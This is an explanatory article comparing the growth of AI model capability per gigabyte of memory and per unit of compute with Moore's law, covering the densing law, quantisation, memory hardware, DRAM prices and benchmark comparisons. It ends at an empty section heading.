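# Does AI capability per gigabyte of memory and per unit of compute follow a trend like Moore's law?

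## What is being measured, and what Moore's law says

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Transistors are the tiny electrical switches in processors and memory, and the growth in their number has been the standard example of fast, predictable technical progress for half a century. Since 2024, several researchers have reported a similar but much faster trend in artificial intelligence, in which the capability developers can get from a given amount of memory or computation appears to double in months. Most of these systems are language models, programs that produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time by doing arithmetic on billions of learned numbers called parameters.

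Forecasters ask about this because memory largely decides where a model can run. A phone with 12 GB of memory leaves about 6 GB for a model, according to *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026), a launch post from PrismML, a company that compresses models. Suppose some capability requires a 54 GB model today. The model would have to shrink ninefold, or a little over three halvings, to fit on the phone. Tsinghua University, in *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, reports that the parameters needed for a given performance have halved every three and a half months. At that rate, a model with the same capability would fit on the phone in 11 months, compared with more than six years at one halving every two years.

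### Doubling times

In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, noted that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year. In 1975 he slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years. A quantity has a fixed doubling time when it grows by a constant percentage. If it goes from Q₁ to Q₂ over a period t, then

doubling time = t ÷ log₂(Q₂ ÷ Q₁)

where the logarithm counts the doublings.

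Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, reports that the best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. That is an increase of about 33 million times, or 25 doublings in 50 years, which closely fits the Moore's law rate of one doubling every two years. The first figure is for the Intel 8008, an early microprocessor. The second is for the M1 Ultra, which Apple (2022) made by joining two M1 Max dies (separate pieces of silicon) in one package. Counting only one die gives 24 doublings, or one every 2.1 years. One doubling makes little difference over 50 years, but many of the AI records span only two or three years, and there it can change the estimated rate a great deal.

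Another version of Moore's law, used in Constantin's *The Transistor Cliff*, concerns the number of transistors that fit on a chip for the same price. The paper finds that the number of transistors per chip has kept rising, but the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011. The number per chip affects what the best hardware can do, while the cost affects what people can afford to run. Neither version measures memory, which manufacturers mostly put on separate chips, and those chips have improved more slowly since about 2010.

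### How a model fills memory

To run a model at full speed, a computer normally holds all of its parameters in working memory. The space they take is

bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Qwen3.6 27B, an open model from April 2026, has 27 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, they take up 54 GB of memory. Quantisation, which stores each parameter in fewer bits, reduces that to 13.5 GB at 4 bits.

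Real files are larger. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a community article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, lists a 4-bit copy of this model at 15 GB, or 4.4 bits per parameter. PrismML puts a good 4-bit copy at 18 GB, or 5.3 bits per parameter. Part of the extra space holds scaling factors, which convert the few permitted values back to the original range. Many builds also keep some sensitive layers at higher precision. In PrismML's own 1-bit version, each parameter is only a plus or a minus, but groups of parameters share 16-bit scaling factors, which raise the average to 1.125 bits per parameter. The whole model takes up 3.9 GB.

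Quantisation can therefore provide only limited growth. Going from 16 bits to 1 bit per parameter doubles the number of parameters that fit in a gigabyte four times, and a laptop owner who already uses 4-bit copies has had two of those doublings. Quantisation also loses some capability. PrismML reports that the average score over 15 benchmarks (standard tests with marked answers) fell from 85.0 to 76.1 in the 1-bit version.

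Parameters are not the only thing in memory. As a language model reads and writes, it stores a "key" and a "value" for every token so far, lists of numbers that it consults when it produces later tokens. This store is the KV cache, and it grows in proportion to the length of the text:

cache bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens

The 2 stands for the key and the value, and a layer has several parallel sets of these, called heads. *Minima-KV* (Kozyrev and Maiboroda, 2026) works this out for Qwen3.6 27B. Only 16 of the model's 64 layers keep a growing cache, while the others keep a state of fixed size. Each of the 16 has 4 key-value heads of 256 numbers, at 2 bytes per number, which gives a total of 65,536 bytes per token. A text of 128K tokens, roughly a long book, needs 8.6 GB of cache, nearly two thirds of the 13.5 GB that the parameters take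 at 4 bits each.

On a phone, the cache runs out of memory sooner. The 1-bit parameters take 3.9 GB of the available 6 GB, leaving about 2 GB for the cache, enough for about 32,000 tokens at that rate. PrismML advertises a context of 262,000 tokens for the same model, which would take about 17 GB of cache unless the software also quantised the cache.

Designers have greatly reduced the memory the cache needs, which a parameter count doesn't show. Llama 3 70B, which Meta released in 2024, uses 327,680 bytes per token, five times as much as Qwen3.6 27B. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) calculates that one sequence of 128,000 tokens adds 42 GB to Llama 3 70B's 140 GB of parameters. Groups of heads in this model share their keys and values, and *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026) estimates that the same sequence would take 336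 GB without that sharing. It also shows that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, stores 57 times less per token and layer than the standard layout would. The cache is negligible for a short question, but it can determine whether a model working through long documents fits in memory.

### Total and active parameters

A dense model uses every parameter for every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides much of its network into blocks called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Mixtral 8x7B has eight experts in each layer and uses two at a time, so only 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters are active for any one token. All 47 billion must still be held in memory. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) stresses this in its worked example, and *Tying the Loop* (2026) notes that it is true of mixture-of-experts models in general.

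Active parameters set the amount of arithmetic, at about two operations per parameter per token. The data that the chip must fetch from memory is a less simple matter, because it depends on how many tokens the chip processes together. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) gives the expected number of experts in use for a batch of b tokens as

experts read = n × (1 − (1 − 1/s)^b)

where n is the number of experts and s is the ratio of all experts to those active per token. For Mixtral, n is 8 and s is 4. One person at a laptop has a batch of one, and the formula gives two experts. A server with a batch of eight already reads 7.2 of the eight experts on average, though it spreads that cost over eight tokens.

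This is why the design suits personal machines with plenty of memory but modest memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can be read from memory. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports that gpt-oss-120B runs at 40 to 60 tokens a second on a high-end MacBook, while a dense model with 70 billion parameters runs at 8 to 12. Only 5.1 billion of gpt-oss-120B's 117 billion parameters are active, but the model still takes up 63 GB at about 4 bits per parameter.

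Any figure for capability "per parameter" is thus ambiguous unless it is labeled as per total or per active parameter. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* rates Mixtral as equal in quality to Llama 2 70B, a dense model. By that rating, Mixtral has about 1.5 times Llama's capability per total parameter, which is the measure to use for memory, and about 5.4 times its capability per active parameter.

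### Three sources of growth

In *Densing Law of LLMs*, Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) proposed expressing a model's capability as a parameter count. They trained a reference family of small models and fitted a curve relating parameter count to test score. A model's effective parameter size is the number of parameters a reference model would need, according to the curve, to match its score. Capability density is the effective size divided by the actual size, so a model with 4 billion parameters and a density of 3 performs like a reference model with 12 billion.

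With that definition, the capability that a buyer gets for a dollar of memory splits into three factors:

effective parameters per dollar = capability density × parameters per gigabyte × gigabytes per dollar

The equation is true by construction, since the actual parameters and the gigabytes cancel. It is useful because it separates three kinds of progress that are often lumped together in headlines. Better training and design raise capability density, quantisation raises the parameters per gigabyte, and cheaper memory raises the gigabytes per dollar. The example's 4-billion-parameter model, stored at exactly 4 bits per parameter, packs 6 billion effective parameters into a gigabyte. Constantin quotes prices of about $3 a gigabyte for ordinary DRAM and $120 for the most advanced HBM (the stacked, faster memory beside AI chips). At those prices, the model gets about 2 billion effective parameters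 per dollar of DRAM and 50 million per dollar of HBM.

When quantities multiply, their growth rates add. The continuous growth rate of anything with doubling time T is ln 2 ÷ T, so the doubling times combine through their reciprocals:

1/T = 1/T(density) + 1/T(parameters per gigabyte) + 1/T(gigabytes per dollar)

Xiao and colleagues do this kind of calculation. Their fitted line for the density of the best open models rises by about 0.007 a day on a logarithmic scale, so density doubles every 99 days (ln 2 ÷ 0.007). They take the doubling time for hardware to be 2.1 years, or 767 days. Together, the two trends give a doubling every 88 days. Hardware progress at roughly the pace of Moore's law therefore shortens the doubling time by only 11 days, and the result depends almost entirely on the estimate of capability density.

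Their hardware figure is also the wrong one for a question about memory, because it measures computing power per dollar. If memory per dollar still grows, but more slowly than that, the combined figure is between 88 and 99 days. If memory becomes more expensive, its growth rate per dollar is negative and the combined figure rises above 99 days.

The equation holds only if the score and the size come from the same copy of the model, because quantising a model raises its parameters per gigabyte but usually lowers its score, and therefore its density. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* uses sizes from compressed copies and scores from the full-precision originals. Its author estimates that this mismatch amounts to one to three points for dense models at 4 bits, and somewhat more for the 2-bit copy at the top of the list.

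### Fixing the memory or fixing the score

One way to measure the trend is to hold memory constant and track the best score. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* does this with the most expensive MacBook Pro, whose memory stayed at 128 GB from May 2024 to May 2026. Over that period, the score of the best open model that fit in memory rose from 10 to 47 on the Intelligence Index, a composite of benchmarks from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The article describes this rise as 2.23 doublings, or one every 10.7 months, and compares it with the 24-month doubling time of Moore's law.

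The improvement is real, but the doubling time is a product of the scale. Transistors are a count, and twice as many is twice as many. A score of 20 on a test does not mean twice the ability of a score of 10. Suppose the index is a percentage of the available points. The points missed then fell from 90 to 53, which is one halving every 31 months, slower than Moore's law. Take instead the odds, points won against points missed, and they double every 8 months. All three figures describe the same models on the same laptop, and nothing in the data favours one over the others. Carrying the 10.7-month rate forward one more year gives a score of 102, past the end of the scale. (The article projects about 75 for that date, which does not follow from its own rate.)

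Thorstad notes that if intelligence had grown in proportion to transistor counts, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in 50 years, and asks what notion of intelligence could make such a claim true. Thorstad also cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration in which computing power rose exponentially and performance only linearly. A steady doubling of a system's inputs can therefore produce a linear rise in its score, so scores alone do not show how fast the inputs grew.

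The alternative is to fix the score and measure how quickly the memory needed to reach it falls. Mistral 7B came out in September 2023. Xiao and colleagues report that MiniCPM-1-2.4B, released just over four months later, matched or beat it with about 35 per cent of the parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, the memory needed fell from 14 GB to under 5 GB, halving roughly every 12 weeks. One hand-picked pair does not establish a trend, but gigabytes are a sound unit for measuring one. They have a true zero, and half of 14 GB is 7 GB however the test is marked, so the halving time can be compared directly with the doubling time of transistor counts. It can also be used to estimate when a given capability will fit on a given device.

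The choice of test still matters, because the memory needed may fall faster for one skill than for another. Contamination matters too, because a small model trained on the test questions will reach the score without having the ability, and the memory needed will seem to have dropped.

Effective parameter size is meant to give the same kind of ratio for models that never scored exactly alike. Xiao and colleagues say that nobody can yet measure absolute capability, so they measure it relative to a reference family of models. This adds the assumption that the reference curve is right. They fitted the link between size and prediction error using models with 5 million to about 800 million parameters, but they rated models with up to 405 billion. If the true curve bends differently above a billion parameters, the effective sizes change, and the doubling time may change too.

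## Industry records of transistors, memory chips and prices

Hardware determines only one of the three factors in capability per dollar, the number of gigabytes a dollar buys. It also determines how fast a model runs. Hardware records go back sixty years, while those for language models go back only a few. Transistor counts, memory capacity, memory bandwidth and prices have changed at very different rates since the mid-2000s, although people often use "Moore's law" to refer to all of them.

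### Moore's two forecasts

In the trade magazine *Electronics* in April 1965, Moore reported that the number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component was doubling every year. That number was about 50 in 1965, and he expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975. Putting fewer components on a chip spreads the fixed cost of the chip and its package over fewer of them, while putting on more makes it more likely that a single defect will ruin the whole chip.

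In 1975 Moore attributed the past growth to larger chips, finer features, and designs that wasted less space between components. He thought the last source was almost used up, so he expected the slower pace to begin by about 1980.

### Dennard scaling and its end

For three decades, smaller transistors were also faster and used less energy. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM gave the rule in 1974. The power that a switching transistor uses is proportional to

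capacitance × voltage² × switching frequency

If engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by a factor k and lower the voltage by the same factor, its capacitance falls by k and it can switch k times as fast, so its power falls by k². Its area also falls by k², so the power per square millimetre stays the same. With k at 1.4, a chip of a given size holds twice as many transistors, runs 40 per cent faster and gets no hotter.

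This stopped in the mid-2000s because engineers could no longer lower the voltage. A transistor that is switched off leaks a little current, and the leakage grows about tenfold each time the threshold voltage (the voltage at which it turns on) drops by a tenth of a volt or less, so supply voltages levelled off near one volt. At constant voltage, a smaller and faster transistor uses as much power as the old one, so doubling the number in the same area doubles the heat. Manufacturers therefore held clock speeds at a few gigahertz and used the extra transistors for more processing units working in parallel. This suited AI because the arithmetic in a neural network is easy to split among them.

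### Has transistor density slowed?

In Thorstad's figures, the number of transistors in the best product on sale doubled every two years up to 2022. *The Memory Wall* (Patel, Koch and Tanj, 2024), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that the number of transistors that fit in a given area has recently grown by 30 to 40 per cent every two years, which is one doubling every four to five years.

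Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, has 80 billion transistors on one die. The B200, which Nvidia announced two years later, has 208 billion on two dies joined in one package. The count per product rose 2.6 times, faster than Moore's law, while the count per die rose by 30 per cent. People who think Moore's law is alive and people who think it is dying can therefore both be right, depending on whether they count transistors per product or per die.

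The disagreement over cost is harder to resolve. Constantin says the cost per transistor levelled off in 2011. Patel and colleagues say it is still falling on the two newest processes of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips. But they also say that density is growing at most half as fast as Moore's law predicts.

### The DRAM cell

Progress in memory chips slowed much more. A DRAM cell stores one bit as electric charge in a capacitor, and a single transistor controls access to it. Dennard invented this design too, in 1967. The cells sit in a grid. To read them, the chip opens a whole row at once, and the charge in each cell flows onto a bitline, a wire shared by the cells in its column.

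The charge is tiny, about 40,000 electrons in a freshly written cell according to Patel and colleagues. It becomes about five times weaker as it spreads along the bitline. A circuit called a sense amplifier compares the bitline with an idle neighbouring bitline, determines whether the bit was a 1 or a 0, and writes the value back at full strength. Because the capacitors leak, the chip has to repeat this for every cell as often as every 32 milliseconds.

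A capacitor is harder to shrink than a transistor because it must hold enough charge for the amplifier to detect, and the charge depends on the surface area of its plates. As designers reduced the capacitor's footprint, they kept that surface area by making it taller. Capacitors are now about 1,000 nanometres tall and a few tens of nanometres wide, a ratio approaching 100 to 1. To make them, manufacturers must etch billions of straight, narrow holes and line each with several flawless layers a few nanometres thick.

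In the best years, DRAM density doubled every 18 months, a rate that multiplies it by 100 in a decade, but in the decade to 2024 it only doubled. Chips of 16 gigabits (2 GB) reached high volume around 2016, and Patel and colleagues found they were still the most common size eight years later.

Manufacturers are still shrinking DRAM cells to some extent, and are now mass-producing a generation with features of about 11.3 nanometres, according to *NOVA* (2026), a chip design paper. The paper explains that as cells of the current type shrink, their resistance rises and their capacitance falls, so they are harder to read and hold their data less well. The industry's next step is to stand the transistor upright under the capacitor, which would reduce the cell to two thirds of its present area. At most, 50 per cent more cells would fit on a chip, and Patel and colleagues expect a real gain of less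 than 30 per cent. At their earlier pace, DRAM makers achieved a gain of that size in under a year.

Memory cells have also stopped getting cheaper to make, even though newer processes fit more of them into a square millimetre. *The Future of Memory* (2025) attributes this to the cost of etching the capacitors and to the complicated transistors needed to limit leakage.

### Memory per AI chip

Because each die improves slowly, makers of AI chips use more dies. Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024) found in *AI and Memory Wall* that the memory attached to a single AI processor had doubled every two years, the same pace as Moore's law.

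Nvidia's products have stayed close to that rate. The V100 of 2017 had 16 GB and the B300 of 2025 has 288 GB, which is 18 times as much, or one doubling every 1.9 years. The V100 had four stacks of four memory dies, each holding 1 GB. The B300 has eight stacks of twelve dies, each holding 3 GB. The capacity of a die therefore tripled, while the number of dies grew sixfold, from 16 to 96. Rubin, the B300's successor in 2026, also has 288 GB, but of the faster HBM4 type.

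Those extra dies are expensive. In HBM, more than 1,200 signal wires run vertically through the stack, taking up so much room that each die is about twice the size of an ordinary one with the same capacity. A flaw in one layer can spoil the whole stack. *Single 32-bit Sub-Channel DDR5 DIMMs* (2026) estimates that HBM uses about three times as much silicon wafer per bit as DDR5, the current standard memory for computers. Patel and colleagues estimate that HBM made up at least half of the H100's manufacturing cost and at least 60 per cent in the generation after it. Besides the supply of memory dies, AI chip production is limited by the equipment and capacity for joining HBM to processors. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that shortages of these have repeatedly held production back.

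### The memory wall

In 1995 the computer scientists William Wulf and Sally McKee warned that processors were improving faster than the memory that feeds them, and that memory would eventually set the speed of the whole machine. They called this the memory wall. Gholami and colleagues checked the prediction against about 20 years of server hardware:

| | Growth every two years | Growth over 20 years |
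|---|---|---|
| Peak arithmetic operations per second | 3.0 times | 60,000 times |
| DRAM bandwidth | 1.6 times | 100 times |
| Interconnect bandwidth (between chips) | 1.4 times | 30 times |

Over that period, the arithmetic that a processor could do for each byte it received from memory grew about 600-fold. Some of that growth came from using shorter numbers, and the same paper attributes a more than tenfold gain in computing capability to the move from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic. A buyer who needs a fixed precision does not get that gain, but even without a factor of ten, arithmetic grew much faster than memory bandwidth.

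Memory speed limits language models more than it limits most programs. To write one token for one user, the chip reads every active parameter from memory and does only about two operations with each. The 4-bit copy of Qwen3.6 27B takes up 13.5 GB, so a computer that reads 500 GB a second can produce at most 37 tokens a second with it, however fast its processor is.

Gholami and colleagues demonstrated the effect on an Intel server processor with two older models of similar layout. BERT-Base reads a whole text in one pass, while GPT-2 writes one token after another. The two need about the same number of operations, but GPT-2 took much longer because it had to fetch its parameters again for every token. A server can use each fetch for many users at once, but someone running a model alone on a laptop cannot, so bandwidth is usually the better guide to speed for that person.

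Bandwidth has continued to rise, mostly through wider connections. An HBM3E stack has 1,024 data lines to the processor, and an HBM4 stack has 2,048. Like the gains in capacity, this gain comes from packaging, and buyers pay more for it.

### Prices up to 2025

The sources disagree about how far memory prices fell before the current shortage. Patel and colleagues report that the price per bit fell tenfold over the decade to 2024, and say that the same drop used to take five years. *The Future of Memory* and *The Kernel's Write* (2026), a paper on cheaper alternatives to DRAM, both report that the cost per byte has been flat for more than a decade. Patel and colleagues' own prices for 16-gigabit chips fit a flat trend better. Those chips cost about $3 a gigabyte when they were new, almost $5 at the peak, and about $3 again in 2024.

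The DRAM market swings between shortage and glut, so any measured price trend depends heavily on the start and end dates. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) finds that ordinary DRAM fell to 0.54 times its 2022 price by 2025. That rate would halve the price every 3.4 years, but three years is too short to separate a trend from the cycle. The same paper finds that the price of HBM per gigabyte rose to 1.35 times its 2023 level by 2025 as manufacturers stacked more dies.

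Computing power per dollar has improved faster. Xiao and colleagues use a doubling time of 2.1 years for it, which is close to Moore's law. Computing power per dollar has grown more slowly than peak operations per chip because AI chips have also become more expensive, and memory accounts for a growing share of their manufacturing cost.

### The shortage of 2026

A gigabyte of HBM takes up about three times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of DDR5, so the supply of ordinary memory tightened when the three big manufacturers (Samsung, SK hynix and Micron) moved production towards memory for AI. Contract prices for conventional DRAM rose by 93 to 98 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce reported in Evertiq's *DRAM prices surge* (2026).

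Worldwide DRAM revenue reached almost $200 billion in the third quarter, 369 per cent more than a year earlier, according to a Counterpoint Research study reported in Le Monde Informatique's *Le chiffre d'affaires mondial de la DRAM bondit de 369 %* (2026). Shipments, measured in bits, rose by about 4 per cent, but 钛媒体's Chinese news brief *机构：三季度全球DRAM营收逼近2000亿美元，同比大增369%* (2026) shows that this is growth on the previous quarter, so the two figures can't be combined to get the annual change in price. If shipments were flat over the full year, the average price per bit was 4.7 times what it had been a year earlier, and if they grew by 20 per cent, it was 3.9 times.

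Quoted prices suggest a rise at least that large. Counterpoint's average DRAM price for the third quarter was $1.90 per gigabit, or about $15 a gigabyte. In TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, a Counterpoint research director recalls prices of 20 to 30 cents per gigabit before the surge. A rise from 25 cents to $1.90 would undo almost nine years of price falls, even at the tenfold-per-decade rate that Patel and colleagues report. HBM4 is heading for $4 per gigabit, or $32 a gigabyte, which is only about twice the average for all DRAM and far below the $120 a gigabyte that Constantin quotes for the most advanced HBM.

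TechRadar also reports that the contract price of a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, doubling about every four and a half months. That is nearly as fast as the reported improvement in models, whose capability density doubles every 99 days in Xiao and colleagues' trend. If that trend held throughout those months, the effective parameters per dollar of this memory took about a year to double, at a constant number of bits per parameter.

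Ordinary memory became scarce partly because people began using AI differently. Revenue from DDR memory grew by 500 per cent over the year, while HBM revenue about doubled. Counterpoint attributes this to AI agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools and so need more ordinary processors with their own memory alongside the AI chips. Le Monde Informatique reports that each central processor in Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems can have 1.5 TB of DRAM, nearly three times as much as the previous generation.

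Prices are still rising, though more slowly. TrendForce forecasts that fourth-quarter prices will rise 10 to 15 per cent for conventional DRAM and 15 to 20 per cent for all DRAM including HBM, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). TrendForce repeated those figures on 1 December. 박 (2026) reports in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* that long-term contracts now cap the price of about half of all purchases. Makers of phones and PCs can hardly absorb further increases. Counterpoint expects supply to stay tight until 2028.

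Memory is becoming the main expense for the big cloud companies. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that DRAM and flash storage will take up 47 per cent of their capital spending in 2026 and 68 per cent in 2027, while total spending rises by half. If so, their spending on memory will more than double in 2027, and their spending on everything else, including buildings and processors, will fall by about 9 per cent.

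New factories may eventually end the shortage, but *The Kernel's Write* argues that the earlier plateau would remain because capacitors are hard to shrink.

### Which records still resemble Moore's law

| Series | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Transistors in the best product (Thorstad) | 2 years |
| Transistors per unit of area (Patel and colleagues) | 4 to 5 years |
| DRAM bits per unit of area (Patel and colleagues) | 10 years |
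| Memory per AI chip (Gholami and colleagues) | 2 years |
| DRAM bandwidth (Gholami and colleagues) | 3 years |
| Computing power per dollar (Xiao and colleagues) | 2.1 years |
| Gigabytes of DRAM per dollar, before 2026 | 3 years at best, possibly no growth |

Memory capacity per AI chip and computing power per dollar match Moore's law most clearly. Transistor density matches only if one counts whole packages, and bandwidth has grown more slowly for decades. Gigabytes per dollar, which matters most to someone buying memory for a model, was the furthest from Moore's law even before 2026 and has fallen since.

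The match for memory capacity also depends on buyers paying for six times as many dies. Data centres have done so, but laptop and phone makers are much less able to. On a machine whose memory has not grown, such as the 128 GB MacBook Pro, nearly all of the recent gain in capability has had to come from better models.

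## Benchmark skill per parameter across released models

According to the densing law, the best-known estimate of how fast models improve at a fixed size, the highest capability density among open models doubles about every three and a half months, about seven times the rate of Moore's law. Xiao and colleagues published the first version in December 2024, and a longer version was the cover article of *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025. Capability density is a much less direct measure than a transistor count, because effective parameters have to be inferred from test scores.

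### From a test score to an effective size

Xiao and colleagues convert test scores into model sizes using the model's loss on the correct answers, a measure of how badly it predicts their text. This loss falls smoothly as models grow, while a test score can stay near the guessing rate over a wide range of sizes and then climb quickly.

They first trained the small reference models on different amounts of text and fitted

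L = a·N^(−α) + b·D^(−β)

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The first term shrinks as the model grows, and the second shrinks as it trains on more text. They then fitted the score S to the loss with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

S = d + c ÷ (1 + e^(γ(L − l)))

Here d is the score from guessing, d + c is the highest score the curve allows, l is the loss at the midpoint, and γ sets the steepness. This second fit also used larger, well-trained models. The curve was fitted to those with fewer than 4 billion parameters. Two with tens of billions were held back, and the curve predicted their scores well.

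To rate a released model, they run both equations backwards. Its score gives a loss, and the loss gives an effective size N̂:

L = l + (1/γ)·ln(c/(S − d) − 1)

N̂ = ((L − b·D₀^(−β)) ÷ a)^(−1/α)

The loss depends on the amount of training text as well as the model's size, so the reference model's training text, D₀, is fixed at 1 trillion tokens. Capability density is N̂ ÷ N, where N̂ is the number of parameters the reference model would need to match a given model's performance and N is the number that model actually has.

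Both steps magnify errors. If a test has four options per question and the curve levels off at a perfect score, a rise from 95 to 97 per cent changes the inferred loss about five times as much as a rise from 60 to 62 per cent. The exponent −1/α then turns small differences in loss into large differences in size. *MiniCPM* (2024), a report on small models from the same research group, fitted a similar law and found an average α of 0.29. At that value, a 10 per cent drop in the size-dependent part of the loss raises the effective size by 44 per cent.

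The method also relies on the Tsinghua University team's stated hypothesis that fully trained models made by the same process have the same density whatever their size, so the team gives every reference model a density of 1. This hypothesis fits poorly with the team's explanation of progress, that better data, algorithms and designs raise α. If a new family of models has a higher exponent α′ and the same a, and text is plentiful, its density is N^(α′/α − 1), which increases with size. Raising α from 0.29 to 0.30 would give a density of 2.0 at 1 billion parameters and 2.4 at 100 billion. That gap is small, but larger changes in α would make it matter, since the law's main use is to predict when a large model's ability will fit into a small one. Lowering a instead would raise the density equally at every size.

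### The fitted rate

The first version rates 29 open base models on five benchmarks. These are MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects), BBH (reasoning puzzles), MATH (competition mathematics), and HumanEval and MBPP (short programming tasks). It starts with Meta's Llama-1 in February 2023, because most earlier open models scored too poorly on these tests to be rated. Xiao and colleagues then fitted a line to the logarithm of the highest density so far,

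ln(ρ_max) = A·t + B

with t in days. They found A = 0.0073, so density doubled every 95 days (ln 2 ÷ 0.0073), and the line accounted for 91 per cent of the variation. Llama-1 had a density below 0.1. Google's Gemma-2-9B and the group's own MiniCPM-3-4B, both from 2024, reached about 3. The 99-day figure comes from a revision, in which the authors rounded the slope to 0.007.

The journal version covers 51 models and runs to April 2025. Its estimated doubling time is 3.5 months (about 107 days), which implies a roughly 170-fold rise over the 26 months. Adding 22 models and more than half a year of data lengthened the doubling time by about an eighth, a fairly small change for an estimate of this kind. The data end too early to show whether the rate has held since.

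Using MMLU alone, "Densing Law of LLMs" extends the trend back to GPT-3 in 2020 and fits separate lines before and after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. The slope rose from 0.0048 a day to 0.0073, so the doubling time fell from 144 days to 95. The paper attributes the change to more investment and to a growing supply of good small models that researchers with modest hardware could work on. This explanation is plausible, but if it is right, the densing law describes a well-funded period, and the trend could slow again if spending fell.

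Xiao and colleagues infer that as the parameters needed for a given level of ability fall, so does the cost of running a model at that level. They note that the price of a million tokens from a model at least as good as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 in December 2022 to $0.075 in August 2024, halving every 2.6 months. This is slightly faster than density alone would give, and they credit the difference to better software for serving models. They also advise developers against very long and expensive training runs, since a competitor will soon match the result with a smaller model.

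### MiniCPM and Mistral

The paper's example, Mistral 7B and MiniCPM-2.4B, can be checked against published scores. The two models came out 127 days apart. From 7 billion to 2.4 billion, the parameter count halved about one and a half times, or once every 82 days.

The 2.4 billion figure excludes the embeddings, the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers. *MiniCPM* reports another 0.3 billion parameters for these, and they take up memory like any others. With embeddings included, the parameter count fell from 7.2 to 2.7 billion in the 127 days between the two releases. That is equivalent to halving every 89 days, still close to the fitted line. At 16 bits per parameter, the smaller model needs 5.4 GB with its embeddings.

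The harder problem is whether the two models are equally good. The same report tested both:

| Test | MiniCPM-2.4B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 53.5 | 62.7 |
| BBH | 36.9 | 41.1 |
| HellaSwag (everyday common sense) | 68.3 | 80.4 |
| HumanEval | 50.0 | 27.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 53.8 | 33.1 |
| MATH | 10.2 | 5.0 |
| Average of all 11 tests | 52.3 | 49.0 |

MiniCPM-2.4B is far better than the Mistral model at programming and mathematics but clearly worse on MMLU and common sense. On MMLU alone, this pair shows no halving in the parameters needed for a given score. But MiniCPM-2.4B matched Falcon-40B on MMLU, a model about eight months older and fifteen times larger, and that pair would give a halving every two months. Choosing different pairs and tests can give almost any rate. The comparison with Mistral also favours MiniCPM, whose training included a final stage on instructions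 and answers, while the Mistral model was a base model.

Scores for the same model also differ between laboratories. *MiniCPM* gives Qwen1.5-1.8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, 3.3 on MATH and 5.5 on HumanEval. Alibaba's own *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) gives it 10.1 and 20.1. The higher MATH score matches that of MiniCPM-2.4B, while the lower one is about a third of it. Differences in prompts and in how testers extract answers can cause gaps this large. Xiao and colleagues preferred the scores in each developer's own report, so their data combine many different test procedures. The errors probably average out to some extent over dozens of models, but they can still affect a line through the record-holders, because a generous test procedure makes a model more likely to set a record.

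### Combining the law with Moore's law

Xiao and colleagues' combined doubling time of 88 days is consistent with the rounded slope of 0.007, while the unrounded slope of 0.0073 would give 85 days. They describe the hardware factor as growth in transistor density, but it is the trend in computing power per dollar, which does not determine whether a model fits in memory.

The table repeats the calculation with other hardware trends, using both the revised density estimate and the one in the journal:

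| Hardware trend | Its doubling time | Combined, density at 99 days | Combined, density at 107 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar | 2.1 years | 88 days | 94 days |
| DRAM bandwidth | 3 years | 91 days | 97 days |
| DRAM bits per unit of area | 10 years | 96 days | 104 days |
| No hardware progress | none | 99 days | 107 days |

A difference of a week or two per doubling compounds over several years. In three years, computing power per dollar grows 2.7-fold at the paper's rate, while DRAM density grows only 1.2-fold. A device limited by memory would therefore hold a model less than half the effective size that the paper's calculation implies.

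This is about as large as the uncertainty in the density trend. The same group has estimated doubling times of 95 and 107 days, and over the same three years the shorter one produces 2.4 times as much growth.

### Beyond the reference models

Gemma-2-9B has a density of 3, which gives it an effective size of about 27 billion parameters, more than thirty times the size of the largest reference model (about 0.8 billion). The step from size to loss is extrapolated across this gap. The paper's successful check on two larger models does not validate that extrapolation, because it tested the step from loss to score.

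An error in extrapolating the curve beyond the reference models would change the trend's slope as well as its level. The 7-billion-parameter Llama-1 has a density below 0.1, so its effective size is under 0.7 billion parameters, within the range of the reference models. The later record-holders have effective sizes far above that range. If the true curve bends above 0.8 billion parameters, only the later models' density ratings would change.

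Holding α at 0.29 within the measured range and varying it above that gives an estimate of the likely error. If α were 0.25 above 0.8 billion parameters, the reference family would need about 47 billion parameters to match Gemma-2-9B, and Gemma-2-9B's density would rise to about 5. If α were 0.35, that density would fall to 1.6. Across this range of α, the doubling time would be between 80 and 115 days instead of 95. An error of this size would matter for a long forecast, but the trend would still be several times faster than Moore's law.

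### Fitting a line to the records

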